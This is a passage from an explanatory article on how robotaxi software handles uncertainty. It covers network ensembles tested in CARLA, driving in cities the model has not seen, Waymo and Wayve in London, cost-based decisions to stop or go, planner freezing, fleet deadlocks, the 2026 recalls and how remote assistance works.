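| Slowly round the disc | −4 | −3.5 | −4.5 | −4 | −4.5 | 0.17 |

A car that relied on network 1 or network 2 alone, or that averaged all three, would drive straight over the disc. Under the worst-case rule the car goes round it, because network 3 gives the straight plan a very poor score and no network scores the slow plan that badly.

The estimate fails when the networks all make the same mistake, which can happen if their training has the same gap. If all three had scored the straight plan at −1, the variance would have been zero and the car would have gone straight over with no warning.

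### The 2020 experiment

Filos and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, an open driving simulator. They trained every model on drives by CARLA's own rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, Town01. They then tested the models on features absent from the training, including roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles. They ran each scene ten times with random starting conditions, and counted a run as a success only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. They assumed perfect positioning and a working navigation system, so map and route errors could not affect the result.

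| Method | Abnormal turns (70 trials) | Hills (40) | Roundabouts (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating, camera | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Learning by Cheating, exact simulator data | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Deep imitative model, a single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst-case rule | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

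The ensembles did best on all three tasks, although the margins of error are wide. On abnormal turns, the worst-case ensemble's lead of 13 percentage points over the single network is smaller than its standard error of 14. The gain on roundabouts is more convincing, but the best method still failed there more than half the time.

Two of the older methods, the deep imitative model and the camera version of Learning by Cheating, had scored almost 100% on CARLA's usual test, in which models train in Town01 and drive in Town02. Evidently, they could handle a new town when its roads had familiar shapes. The paper's discussion gives their roundabout scores as "almost 0%", but its results table lists 20% and 8%.

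The version of Learning by Cheating in the second row of the table received exact data from the simulator instead of camera images, and it still failed all 50 roundabout trials. Better sensors would not have helped it, because the problem was what it had learned to do with the information.

To test whether disagreement between networks could warn of a crash, the researchers collected 50 crash scenes for each method and checked the uncertainty four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful signal but the single network's likelihood score was not, which supports comparing several networks.

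A variant of the method requested a demonstration from an expert when the variance of the chosen plan passed a threshold, then followed the demonstration and updated its networks. The team set the threshold on separate data to keep the share of missed warnings at a chosen level. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, though Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method may lose earlier skills and need many examples. The expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which could take over at once.

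How often such a system asks for help depends on the planning rule as well as the street. In the mini-roundabout example, with a variance threshold of 1, a car that averages the scores would choose the straight plan, find a variance of 4.67 and ask for help. A car using the worst-case rule would choose the slow plan, find a variance of 0.17 and carry on.

### Driving in a city the model has not seen

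Since 2020, researchers have increasingly tested this problem on recordings from real cities. They often pair Boston with Singapore because two public datasets, nuScenes and nuPlan, include both. *CityGen* (2026), for instance, presents a benchmark that trains models only on data from Singapore and tests them on Boston.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a model to imitate human drivers in 3,200 short scenarios from Boston and then tested it in a simulation of Singapore's streets. Without retraining, it reached its goal in 42% of the scenarios. A model trained on 3,200 Singapore scenarios reached its goal in only 55% when tested in Singapore. Much of the failure therefore came from weak imitation with limited data, and the move from Boston accounts for about 13 percentage points.

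The kinds of failure also differed. The Boston model left the road in 36% of all scenarios, sometimes also hitting another vehicle. In another 20.5%, it neither crashed nor left the road but ran out of time, because each scenario lasted only nine seconds. These timeouts are the test's closest measure of stopping, though a car that was only slow would also count. When the Singapore model drove in Boston, timeouts were the most common failure, at a third of all scenarios.

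Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston model in simulation on a map of Singapore, without recordings of Singapore drivers. Copies of the model drove among each other, with rewards for reaching a goal and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. Success rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on how the researchers balanced success against human-like driving. Similar training on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore, so the local map mattered. In nearly all of the remaining failures, the car ran out of time.

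This is a large improvement, but the simulation gave the model the road geometry and the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. The paper also warns that the maps can leave out kerbside parking, which makes many narrow streets difficult. Waymo funded the lead author.

Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right, so comparing the two cities mixes the effects of layout and traffic rules. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides some evidence that the rules are not the only factor. It trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, only on Boston data and tested it in three Singapore districts. The position error is the average distance between the model's planned path and the one the human driver took.

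| District | Position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (training city) | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

Traffic keeps left in all three districts, yet the collision rate in Holland Village was five times that in Queenstown. The difference must have a local cause, perhaps the streets, the traffic or the particular scenes in the test. Letting the model adjust itself as it drove reduced errors in every district, but they stayed well above the Boston level.

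Other results suggest that ordinary test scores are too high. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes were within four metres of a training scene. They divided the same cities into separate areas for training and testing, then compared models trained on the original split with models trained on the new one, using 7,941 scenes that neither group had trained on.

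Models trained without data from the test locations scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100. The score of a simple model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, fell by only 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive had the largest drop. Its score fell by 6.9 points in places that one of the original training drives had passed through, and by 0.7 points elsewhere. The share of scenes where DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

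Some of the models even drew roads outside the view of every camera if earlier training drives had gone there, so in effect they had memorised a map. This happened even when the researchers removed the part of the training that taught the models to draw maps.

Researchers still disagree about how much memory matters. Poh and colleagues cite work by Löwens and colleagues that left Pittsburgh out of the training data and found no drop in one model's score. The benchmark in that work partly uses computer-generated views from positions off the original path. Poh and colleagues also left Pittsburgh out, but they tested two other models on ordinary recordings. Each model's score fell by about 11 points in Pittsburgh and by less than one point in the other cities. Poh and colleagues did not test whether the drop also occurs with the computer-generated views.

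Better results come from simulators that generate huge amounts of varied practice. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving models entirely by trial and error on real street maps filled with randomly placed roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. The models could drive in new cities without retraining and learned to keep left without explicit instruction. This simulator also gives the models the road layout directly, so the result concerns planning rather than perception.

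Models can now train on far more varied streets than in 2020, and a map of a new city can replace much of the local driving data, at least in simulation. A model still tends to drive worse in a new city if it hasn't been adapted to it. The newer scores can't be compared directly with those of Filos and colleagues, because the tasks and measures are different. The newer tests also mostly measure how well a model drives, not whether its uncertainty rises before it fails. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) does use uncertainty, but to select the most informative data from a new city for further training. A robotaxi company also needs rising uncertainty to serve as a warning, because without one nothing prompts the car to slow down or ask for help before it fails.

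### Waymo and Wayve in London

London has become a test of two approaches. Waymo relies heavily on maps made in advance, while Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, says its system needs no high-definition maps.

Waymo still maps each new area before its system starts operating there. It values the maps because they show what lies ahead and help the car locate itself precisely, even in tunnels or between tall buildings. The maps can also include local rules. In San Francisco, for example, cars must not pass a bus at more than 10 mph in certain marked zones, and Waymo encodes those zones.

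Before letting its software drive in London, Waymo also trained it in a simulated version of the city, using data from tens of thousands of miles that its staff drove there by hand. Panigrahi, Waymo's product chief, told Koopman that the company trains its AI models on data from the whole fleet and that they improve as the data become more diverse. So when its cars have trouble with a street, Waymo can correct the map, change the routing (as it did for Elder Street) or retrain the networks.

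Wayve argues that mapping each city and tuning the software for it is too slow, and that a model with broad enough experience can drive on streets it has never encountered. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a tour of 90 cities in 90 days with a single model and no retraining. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision, half of that time in dense urban areas. The website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan later gave the total as more than 500 cities.

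The tour was a less severe test than the headline suggests, because Wayve already had some data from all but about 13 of the cities (14%), even though 62% were new to its test fleet. Wayve gives no figure for how often the supervisors took over. It has also used local data to adapt to a new country. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that its model approached its UK performance in the United States after 500 hours of additional American training data.

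London is also a poor place to test Wayve's claim, because the company has long collected training data there. Its cars may do well on the city's crooked streets because the model can generalize to new streets, or because many of these streets were in its training data. Poh and colleagues did not test Wayve's model, but their results show that a system without a prior map can still remember places. A stronger test would use parts of London that Wayve had kept out of its training data.

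The public evidence on Wayve's performance in London is encouraging but limited. The Independent's *Robotaxis are coming to London* reports that a Wayve car completed a three-mile loop in north London without problems during a demonstration ride for the Associated Press. In September 2026, Uber began offering rides in Wayve-equipped cars, each with a supervisor on board. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) reported 15 cars, while Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, reported 12.

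The cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*), so the supervisor's presence does not by itself show that the software needs one. A separate permit for driverless services exists, but Uber and Wayve didn't use it.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told CBS News that London has more than 10 times as much roadwork as cities like San Francisco. A colleague put it at 20 times in The Straits Times' *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*. Neither report explains how the figure was calculated, but if either is roughly right, the roadwork would seriously challenge any company that depends on up-to-date maps. It would also challenge Wayve, whose software has to interpret each new set of cones without a map of the road underneath.

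Waymo's results in London are equally hard to judge. Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London* quotes a Waymo co-founder as saying that the company's core driving AI was "generalizing very well" there, but gives no numbers. On 20 October 2026, Waymo still aimed to open its London service that year, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026). By mid-November, the expected date had moved to 2027. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) attributes the delay to a missing permit and missing guidelines from Transport for London, while Kersley also mentions the limits of the technology.

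Without takeover rates for the same kinds of street, nobody outside the companies can say which approach leaves a car stuck less often. A Waymo car can go wrong if its map is out of date. A Wayve car avoids that risk because it has no such map, but it has to work out from its sensors and training what a good map would have supplied in advance.

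## How uncertainty turns into a stop

When the software signals uncertainty, the planner decides whether the car goes ahead, waits briefly or requests help from a person working remotely, so the warning alone does not stop the car. The decision depends on how likely a crash seems and on how serious a problem the planner's designers consider a stopped car to be.

### Going, waiting and asking

A simple version of the decision is to proceed only if

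p × C < S

where p is the probability that going ahead leads to a crash, C is the cost of the crash and S is the cost of stopping. Suppose C is 1,000 and S is 5, in any unit that suits both. The car may then move when p is below 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005, or one chance in 200. If S is zero, the condition becomes p × 1,000 < 0, which no probability can satisfy, so the car may never move, however small the risk.

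Nobody would set S to zero on purpose, because the car would never leave the depot, but it is easier to leave out part of S by mistake. Suppose that 1 of the 5 units is the passenger's lost time and the other 4 are harm to people outside the car, such as the drivers queuing behind it. A planner that counts only the passenger has an S of 1 and moves only when p is below 0.001. At a junction where p is 0.003, it stops, although it would have gone with an S of 5. If the car is empty, this planner's S is zero. Leaving out the harm to others therefore causes unnecessary stops, even if every estimate of crash risk is correct.

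Some planners prohibit any path with a possible collision instead of assigning the collision a cost. This has the same effect as making C infinite, since no delay can outweigh it. If every path that moves the car is prohibited, the only plan left is to stop.

Waiting and asking for help can enter the same calculation. Suppose a minute's standstill costs 5, so three seconds cost 0.25. At the fork described earlier, where a van may go left or right, p is 0.01 now but falls to 0.001 once the van has committed itself. At the mini-roundabout, p is also 0.01, but waiting doesn't reduce it because the layout stays the same. A remote helper takes a minute to answer and brings p down to 0.0005 in either place. The expected costs, again with invented numbers, are:

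| Scene | Go now | Wait 3 seconds, then go | Ask, wait a minute, then go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork with a van | 10 | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| Mini-roundabout | 10 | 10.25 | 5.5 |

The car should wait at the fork and ask at the mini-roundabout. If the helper took five minutes to answer, asking would carry a penalty of 25.5, and going ahead at once would have the lowest penalty in the second row. The right amount of caution therefore depends partly on how quickly help comes.

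### How a short wait becomes a long one

Since the planner repeats its calculation many times a second, a car can wait for a long time without choosing a long wait. *The Irrational Machine* (2025), a study of how robot planners get stuck, describes one such pattern, which it calls "paralysis". At each replan, doing nothing for one more step scores slightly better than committing to either of two similar paths, so the robot keeps planning and never moves.

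Using the numbers above, suppose going ahead has a p of 0.001 and so costs 1, while a tenth of a second's delay costs only about 0.008. A planner that compares these two figures will wait, and a tenth of a second later it will make the same comparison and wait again. After 12 seconds, the delays add up to more than the risk the car was avoiding, and after a minute they add up to five times as much.

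The comparison should include how long the wait is likely to last and whether anything will change during it. Designers can also add a rule that makes the planner commit to a minimum step, or one that stops it from switching plans unless the new plan is clearly better, which engineers call hysteresis. *The Irrational Machine* lists the lack of such rules among the realistic causes of paralysis, along with a map that flickers between two interpretations and safety margins so wide that they rule out both first steps. A junction where the lane markings disagree with the prior map might cause the flicker.

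Some planners let an uncertain car proceed cautiously instead of stopping. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes one that plans for both the most likely outcome and a much more pessimistic one. At a blind corner, for instance, the car could creep forward on the assumption that nothing is coming, as long as it could still brake if a hidden car appeared. Creeping also gives the sensors a better view, which may show whether anything is coming. The method assumes that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, so it handles hidden traffic better than a layout the software has misread.

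### The freezing robot problem

Better predictions are often not enough to prevent needless stops. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) showed this for robots moving through crowds of pedestrians. Once a crowd became complex enough, the planner rated every path forward as unsafe, and the robot froze or made pointless evasive moves. A workable path usually existed, but the planner missed it because it predicted where each person would go without accounting for how people make room for one another.

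*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman's 2013 doctoral thesis, develops the point with the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards a robot, leaving no gap it can fit through. Even if the planner predicts exactly where each person is heading, it finds no way through, although they would willingly move apart to let the robot pass. In the thesis, one robot took such an evasive route around people in a cafeteria that it hit a wall.

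The same thing can happen on a narrow street. Suppose parked cars leave five metres of clear road, and an oncoming car, two metres wide, is driving down the middle. That leaves 1.5 metres on each side, too little for a robotaxi that is also two metres wide. If the cars each moved to their own side, they could pass with a metre to spare. But a planner that treats the other car's path as fixed will stop, even if it predicts that path perfectly.

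The remedy is to estimate the paths together. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, write the joint probability as

p(fᴿ, f | z) = ψ(fᴿ, f) × p(f | z) × p(fᴿ | z)

Here fᴿ is the robot's path, f stands for everyone else's paths, and z is what the sensors have recorded so far. The last two terms describe where each party would go if the other were absent. The factor ψ is close to zero for combinations of paths in which the robot and the others collide, and close to one otherwise.

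On the five-metre street, suppose that the oncoming driver alone would stay central with probability 0.7 and keep to one side with probability 0.3. The robotaxi alone would continue with probability 0.9 and stop with probability 0.1. With ψ set to 0 for a collision and 1 otherwise, the four combinations score as follows:

| Robotaxi | Oncoming car | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Stays central | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0 = 0 |
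| Continues | Keeps to one side | 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.27 |
| Stops | Stays central | 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07 |
| Stops | Keeps to one side | 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03 |

In the highest-scoring combination, the robotaxi continues and the other driver moves over. A planner that treated the cars separately would have estimated a 70% chance of a collision and stopped the robotaxi.

Trautman tested the idea with a real robot in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, over 488 runs at busy times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the fullest version of the cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation, and so assumed nobody would make room, behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative planner.

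A cafeteria robot moves at walking pace, though, and a bump there does far less harm than a collision between cars. A planner can also overestimate how much others will cooperate. Trautman and Patel found that one of their methods had no collisions in a popular crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs against recordings of real pedestrians. They attributed this to the simulated people giving way too readily. A robotaxi trained with simulated drivers that yield as readily might try to enter gaps that real drivers would not open.

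By 2017, models of this kind of cooperation had become common in crowd research. Freezing is still a problem, partly because some planners deliberately prepare for the worst that others could do. According to the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), worst-case planning does not need an accurate forecast of behaviour, only correct limits on how others can move, but it is known to cause freezing in dense crowds.

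Other researchers treat the encounter as a game of chicken, in which each side repeatedly chooses whether to yield. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports fitting such a model in real time to people interacting with a physical vehicle, which it describes as a first. The game explains why a car that always yields may get nowhere, since pedestrians have little reason to wait once they learn that it will stop every time. In earlier virtual reality experiments, people's estimated aversion to a collision seemed too low for real life, so a car that relied on those estimates would probably expect pedestrians to be bolder than they are.

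### The Halting Problem study

"The Halting Problem", a 2023 paper by Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen, examines the same difficulty using videos of the cars in traffic. The researchers analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly filmed by enthusiasts trying out the cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). They studied selected sequences closely to see who moved when and how others responded, but did not try to count how often each kind of event occurred.

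In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, away from any crossing. A car approaches and slows. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family steps into the road, the car starts to move and they jump back. A passenger in the back seat shouts an apology and explains that it is a self-driving car.

The stop removed the immediate risk of a collision but misled the family. People normally assume that a car stopping beside them is giving way, so the family had reason to think they could cross. Stopping therefore changed p in the formula for the next few seconds, because the family's movements depended on the car's. A planner that assumes a stationary car is always safe would not account for this change.

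In another clip, a car at a junction let five others go first even though it had the right of way. Choi, in *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*, reports that the car had failed to recognise that the other vehicles were slowing to let it through. If the other drivers then stop waiting and go, the car has more evidence that they do not yield, and its next decision may be just as cautious.

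According to Choi, the sample mixed Waymo cars with Teslas, which require a person in the driver's seat. Enthusiasts also chose what to film and upload. The study can show how a halt confuses other people, but not how often this happens. It also covers only software from 2023 or earlier.

In 2024, Brown wrote in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that the cars in the group's recordings most often responded to unusual situations by stopping. These situations included a slightly misplaced traffic cone and a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. He and other colleagues have also proposed five elements a car could use to make its intentions clearer: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. To give way to someone, for example, a car could slow early and leave a wide gap instead of braking beside them.

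*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes the same pattern in an airport, based on six hours of video of two kinds of cleaning robot among passengers. In one clip, a robot stops in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. It would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. Everyone waits for a few seconds, then the passengers walk round it. The robot starts again at almost the same moment, and the mother has to pull her child along to get past. The researchers chose clips that showed such trouble clearly, so this study does not give a failure rate either, but it shows that the confusion is not limited to cars or to one company's software.

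In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, Brown describes cars at American four-way stops that take a long time to decide, start at the same moment as another car and then stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan argues that "Stopping is not always the safe option" and that a car should be able to accelerate quickly when somebody makes room for it. Her advice is consistent with the freezing robot result, but it depends on the software correctly recognising when somebody is making room.

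### When cars from one fleet block each other

Two human drivers who meet at a four-way stop may both hesitate, but they differ in patience, and one usually waves or edges forward. Two robotaxis from the same fleet run the same software, so if they meet in mirror-image positions, both may yield, then both start, then both brake. Traffic rules do not always determine which car goes first. Giving priority to the car on the right works when two cars arrive together at right angles, but if four arrive together, each has another car on its right and none may go.

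Two vehicles can deadlock when each yields to the other. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) tested pairs of vehicles, smaller than cars, in which both followed the same rule. Under one rule, each vehicle predicted that its partner would take a contested gap, so both yielded. In clockwise runs, stalls rose from none to an average of 0.42 per run. The vehicles also touched fewer obstacles, but the researchers do not count that as a safety gain, because a stopped vehicle cannot hit an obstacle. Tests against recorded traffic cannot reveal this fault, because a recorded vehicle does not react to the one being tested.

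Cars can break a deadlock by choosing at random. If each of two cars independently goes or waits with equal probability, exactly one will go on half of all attempts, so the deadlock lasts two attempts on average. Cars can also use a record of who goes first, though this works only between cars that share it. In *CoSafe* (2026), a system for coordinating automated cars, the car whose likely path reaches the disputed space first gets priority. The system stores that decision for later steps so the cars don't keep swapping roles. It also starts its search with a plan in which every car brakes, so braking is always available, but it uses that plan only if it finds none that scores better.

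Three well-known standoffs look like deadlocks of this kind, but the evidence is thin in each.

About 20 cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi business, jammed San Gabriel Street in Austin, Texas, one weekend in 2023. Some had turned round and were facing each other with their hazard lights on. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* reports that Cruise blamed heavy foot and vehicle traffic and said its cars were being careful around pedestrians, but footage shows few people near the cars. Cruise said the cars eventually left on their own, while a witness said workers were trying to drive them by remote control. Most of the traffic around each car seems to have been other Cruise cars, but nobody outside the company could establish what started the jam.

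The San Francisco standoff was on Saturday 6 December 2025, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). Three Waymos blocked a dead-end street and shut residents in. Waymo told KTVU, in *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, that two of the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. The third car arrived afterwards and waited for the road to clear, as Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* describes. The jam ended after a Waymo employee came and one car backed out of the way. Two cars had stopped after a collision, which is normally right, and the third had no way past, although videos made it look like a contest over who should go first. The tight turning space mattered here, as it did on Battleview Drive in Atlanta.

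The Miami Beach case comes closest to two cars waiting for each other. In a 21-second video that circulated in 2026, two Waymos sit stopped at a junction near Fifth Street and Alton Road while traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one turns right. Miami New Times could not establish when this happened and got no reply from Waymo. The clip does not show how long the cars had been there, or whether the one that moved acted on its own or after advice from a remote helper.

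### Cars that should have stopped

Waymo has tried to make its cars less hesitant. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. They will now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as many human drivers would. In effect, Waymo has given more weight to S. Bindley also reports that police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn, and that a Waymo startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he was no longer in front of it. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents.

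Two recalls in 2026 concerned cars that went ahead when they should have stopped. The first began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the event in San Antonio. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, states that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The sensors had therefore largely worked, and the fault lay in the car's response. Slowing down makes sense in many uncertain situations because it makes a crash less likely and less severe. It helps much less when the road ahead is impassable at any speed.

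The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions to keep the cars off fast roads that might flood. This narrowed the operational design domain but left the planner's decision unchanged. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report once it could describe that remedy.

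The freeway recall, mentioned earlier for its 13 incidents in construction zones, combined two different faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology:

- On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's explanation is that the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

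The formula shows how the mistaken priority could arise. S should be higher on a freeway than on a side street because stopping there is more dangerous. If S is 50 instead of 5, the car can move when p is below 0.05, a threshold ten times as high. That may be right for an ordinary obstruction, but if the software underestimates the danger of a coned-off lane, the higher threshold makes the car more likely to enter it. The filing does not describe Waymo's actual calculation, and neither recall document lists the company's push for assertiveness as a cause.

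Raising S makes the car readier to move everywhere, including in scenes where it should stop. To see the exchange, imagine 10,000 doubtful scenes. If the car went ahead in all of them, 57 would end in a crash. The software sorts them by estimated risk, and its estimates are right on average:

| Estimated p | Scenes | Crashes if the car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 6,600 | 2 |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 2,000 | 5 |
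| 0.005 to 0.02 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Above 0.02 | 400 | 40 |

The designers now choose the highest p at which the car may move. The total penalty is S times the number of stops plus 1,000 times the number of crashes.

| Car moves if p is below | Stops | Crashes | Total cost if S = 5 | Total cost if S = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,400 | 2 | 19,000 | 70,000 |
| 0.005 | 1,400 | 7 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
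| 0.02 | 400 | 17 | 19,000 | 25,000 |

Moving from the first row to the last removes 3,000 stops and adds 15 crashes. With S at 5, the middle row has the lowest total. With S at 20, perhaps because the designers now count the drivers stuck behind, the last row has the lowest total and the car should accept more risk. A company might reasonably refuse to trade crashes for delays at that rate, but any threshold implies some rate, even if nobody has written it down.

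Neither recalls nor viral videos show where Waymo has set its threshold for stopping, because each source mostly captures one kind of error. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) describes the June recall as Waymo's sixth and lists earlier ones over flooded roads, school buses, and collisions with gates, chains and poles. All of these involved cars that moved when they should have stopped or steered elsewhere. Recalls address safety defects, and stalling that only delays people may never count as one. Viral videos more often show cars that stopped when they should have kept moving.

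Better recognition can reduce both errors. If the software could identify exactly which 57 scenes were dangerous, the car would stop 57 times and never crash. Waymo's freeway remedy, which reached every driverless vehicle by 29 June, improves the recognition of construction zones. It also gives those zones more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Those two changes make the car more cautious, and they could cause some needless slowing on freeways where cones do not mark a construction zone.

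## Asking a person for help, and what happens when help is slow

In the calculation for the mini-roundabout, asking for help was the best choice when an answer took one minute and the worst when it took five. Waymo's helpers normally answer within seconds. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many Waymo cars to ask for help at once that some waited at unlit traffic lights until a helper was free to answer.

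### One request from start to finish

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven developers how their remote assistance works. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo's reply came from Ryan McNamara, its head of operations. In a simple example from the newsletter Changing Lanes, a car asks for help when it comes to a partly closed road and its software has low confidence in its estimate of which lane is open.

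Low confidence triggers a request for help, but a request doesn't always mean that the car is stuck. According to McNamara, a Waymo also contacts remote assistance when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed. Nobody at Waymo watches the car beforehand to judge whether it needs help.

The helper, whom Waymo calls an agent, then reviews data from the car's sensors. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the tools also show the sounds the car detects and its planned next move. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and Motional's agents can use the exterior cameras but not the cabin cameras.

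A Waymo spokesperson told Decrypt that agents mostly answer "multiple-choice questions posed to them by the vehicle", as quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026). At the closed lane, the choices might be left, right or neither. An agent can answer quickly, but the answer may not help if the software has misread the scene and offers no correct option. For other requests, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Waymo's system sends each request only to an agent certified to handle it.

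In the newsletter's example, the agent replies that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The car checks this against its own sensor data and goes if the left lane looks clear. Otherwise, it can ask for clarification or refuse the advice and stay where it is. McNamara describes a real case in which a Waymo delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, and the agent proposed that it rejoin the road.

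A car's behaviour while it waits for help depends on the company and on the question. McNamara writes that a Waymo keeps making its own driving decisions, and that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. However, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that its cars were designed to wait for the reply at dark traffic lights. Motional's cars typically come to a controlled stop and then ask. If nobody answers an Aurora lorry, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

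The companies also plan for a lost connection. Waymo's cars should keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's should move to a safe position and stop. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objects in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on the companies' replies, that such plans assume the car can get off the road without advice. The plans also may not cover a long queue for help, because a car in a queue still has a working connection and may stay in the lane.

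### Who answers, and how many of them there are

The table combines information from the companies' letters with the delay figures they later gave Markey's office. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the helper.

| Company | Where helpers work | Can they drive the car remotely? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
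| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh | No | Not given |

Waymo has a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is fully on the hard shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

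Markey's office criticises Waymo for the longer delay in communicating with agents in the Philippines. The extra tenth of a second each way would matter a great deal for remote driving. For a car that has already stopped and requested help, it matters much less than how soon an agent is free and how long that agent takes to understand the scene.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. About half of the agents work in the United States. The 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so probably fewer are free to answer routine questions.

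Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars need help. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week at the time, or about 40 a minute on average. If each agent could answer one request a minute, together they could handle about 1.75 requests per ride. The real number is unknown because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help.

McNamara argues that a raw count would be a poor measure of how well the software drives, since the car resolves most requests by itself. Markey's office replies, in effect, that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without it. Both points would be easier to assess if companies published how many requests cars send and how many they cannot resolve without an answer. The second number matters more for staffing. Motional has published data a little closer to this. About 90% of its remote interactions in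 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, which the company credits to better lane changes and avoidance. The figures do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

### When the car's own check goes wrong

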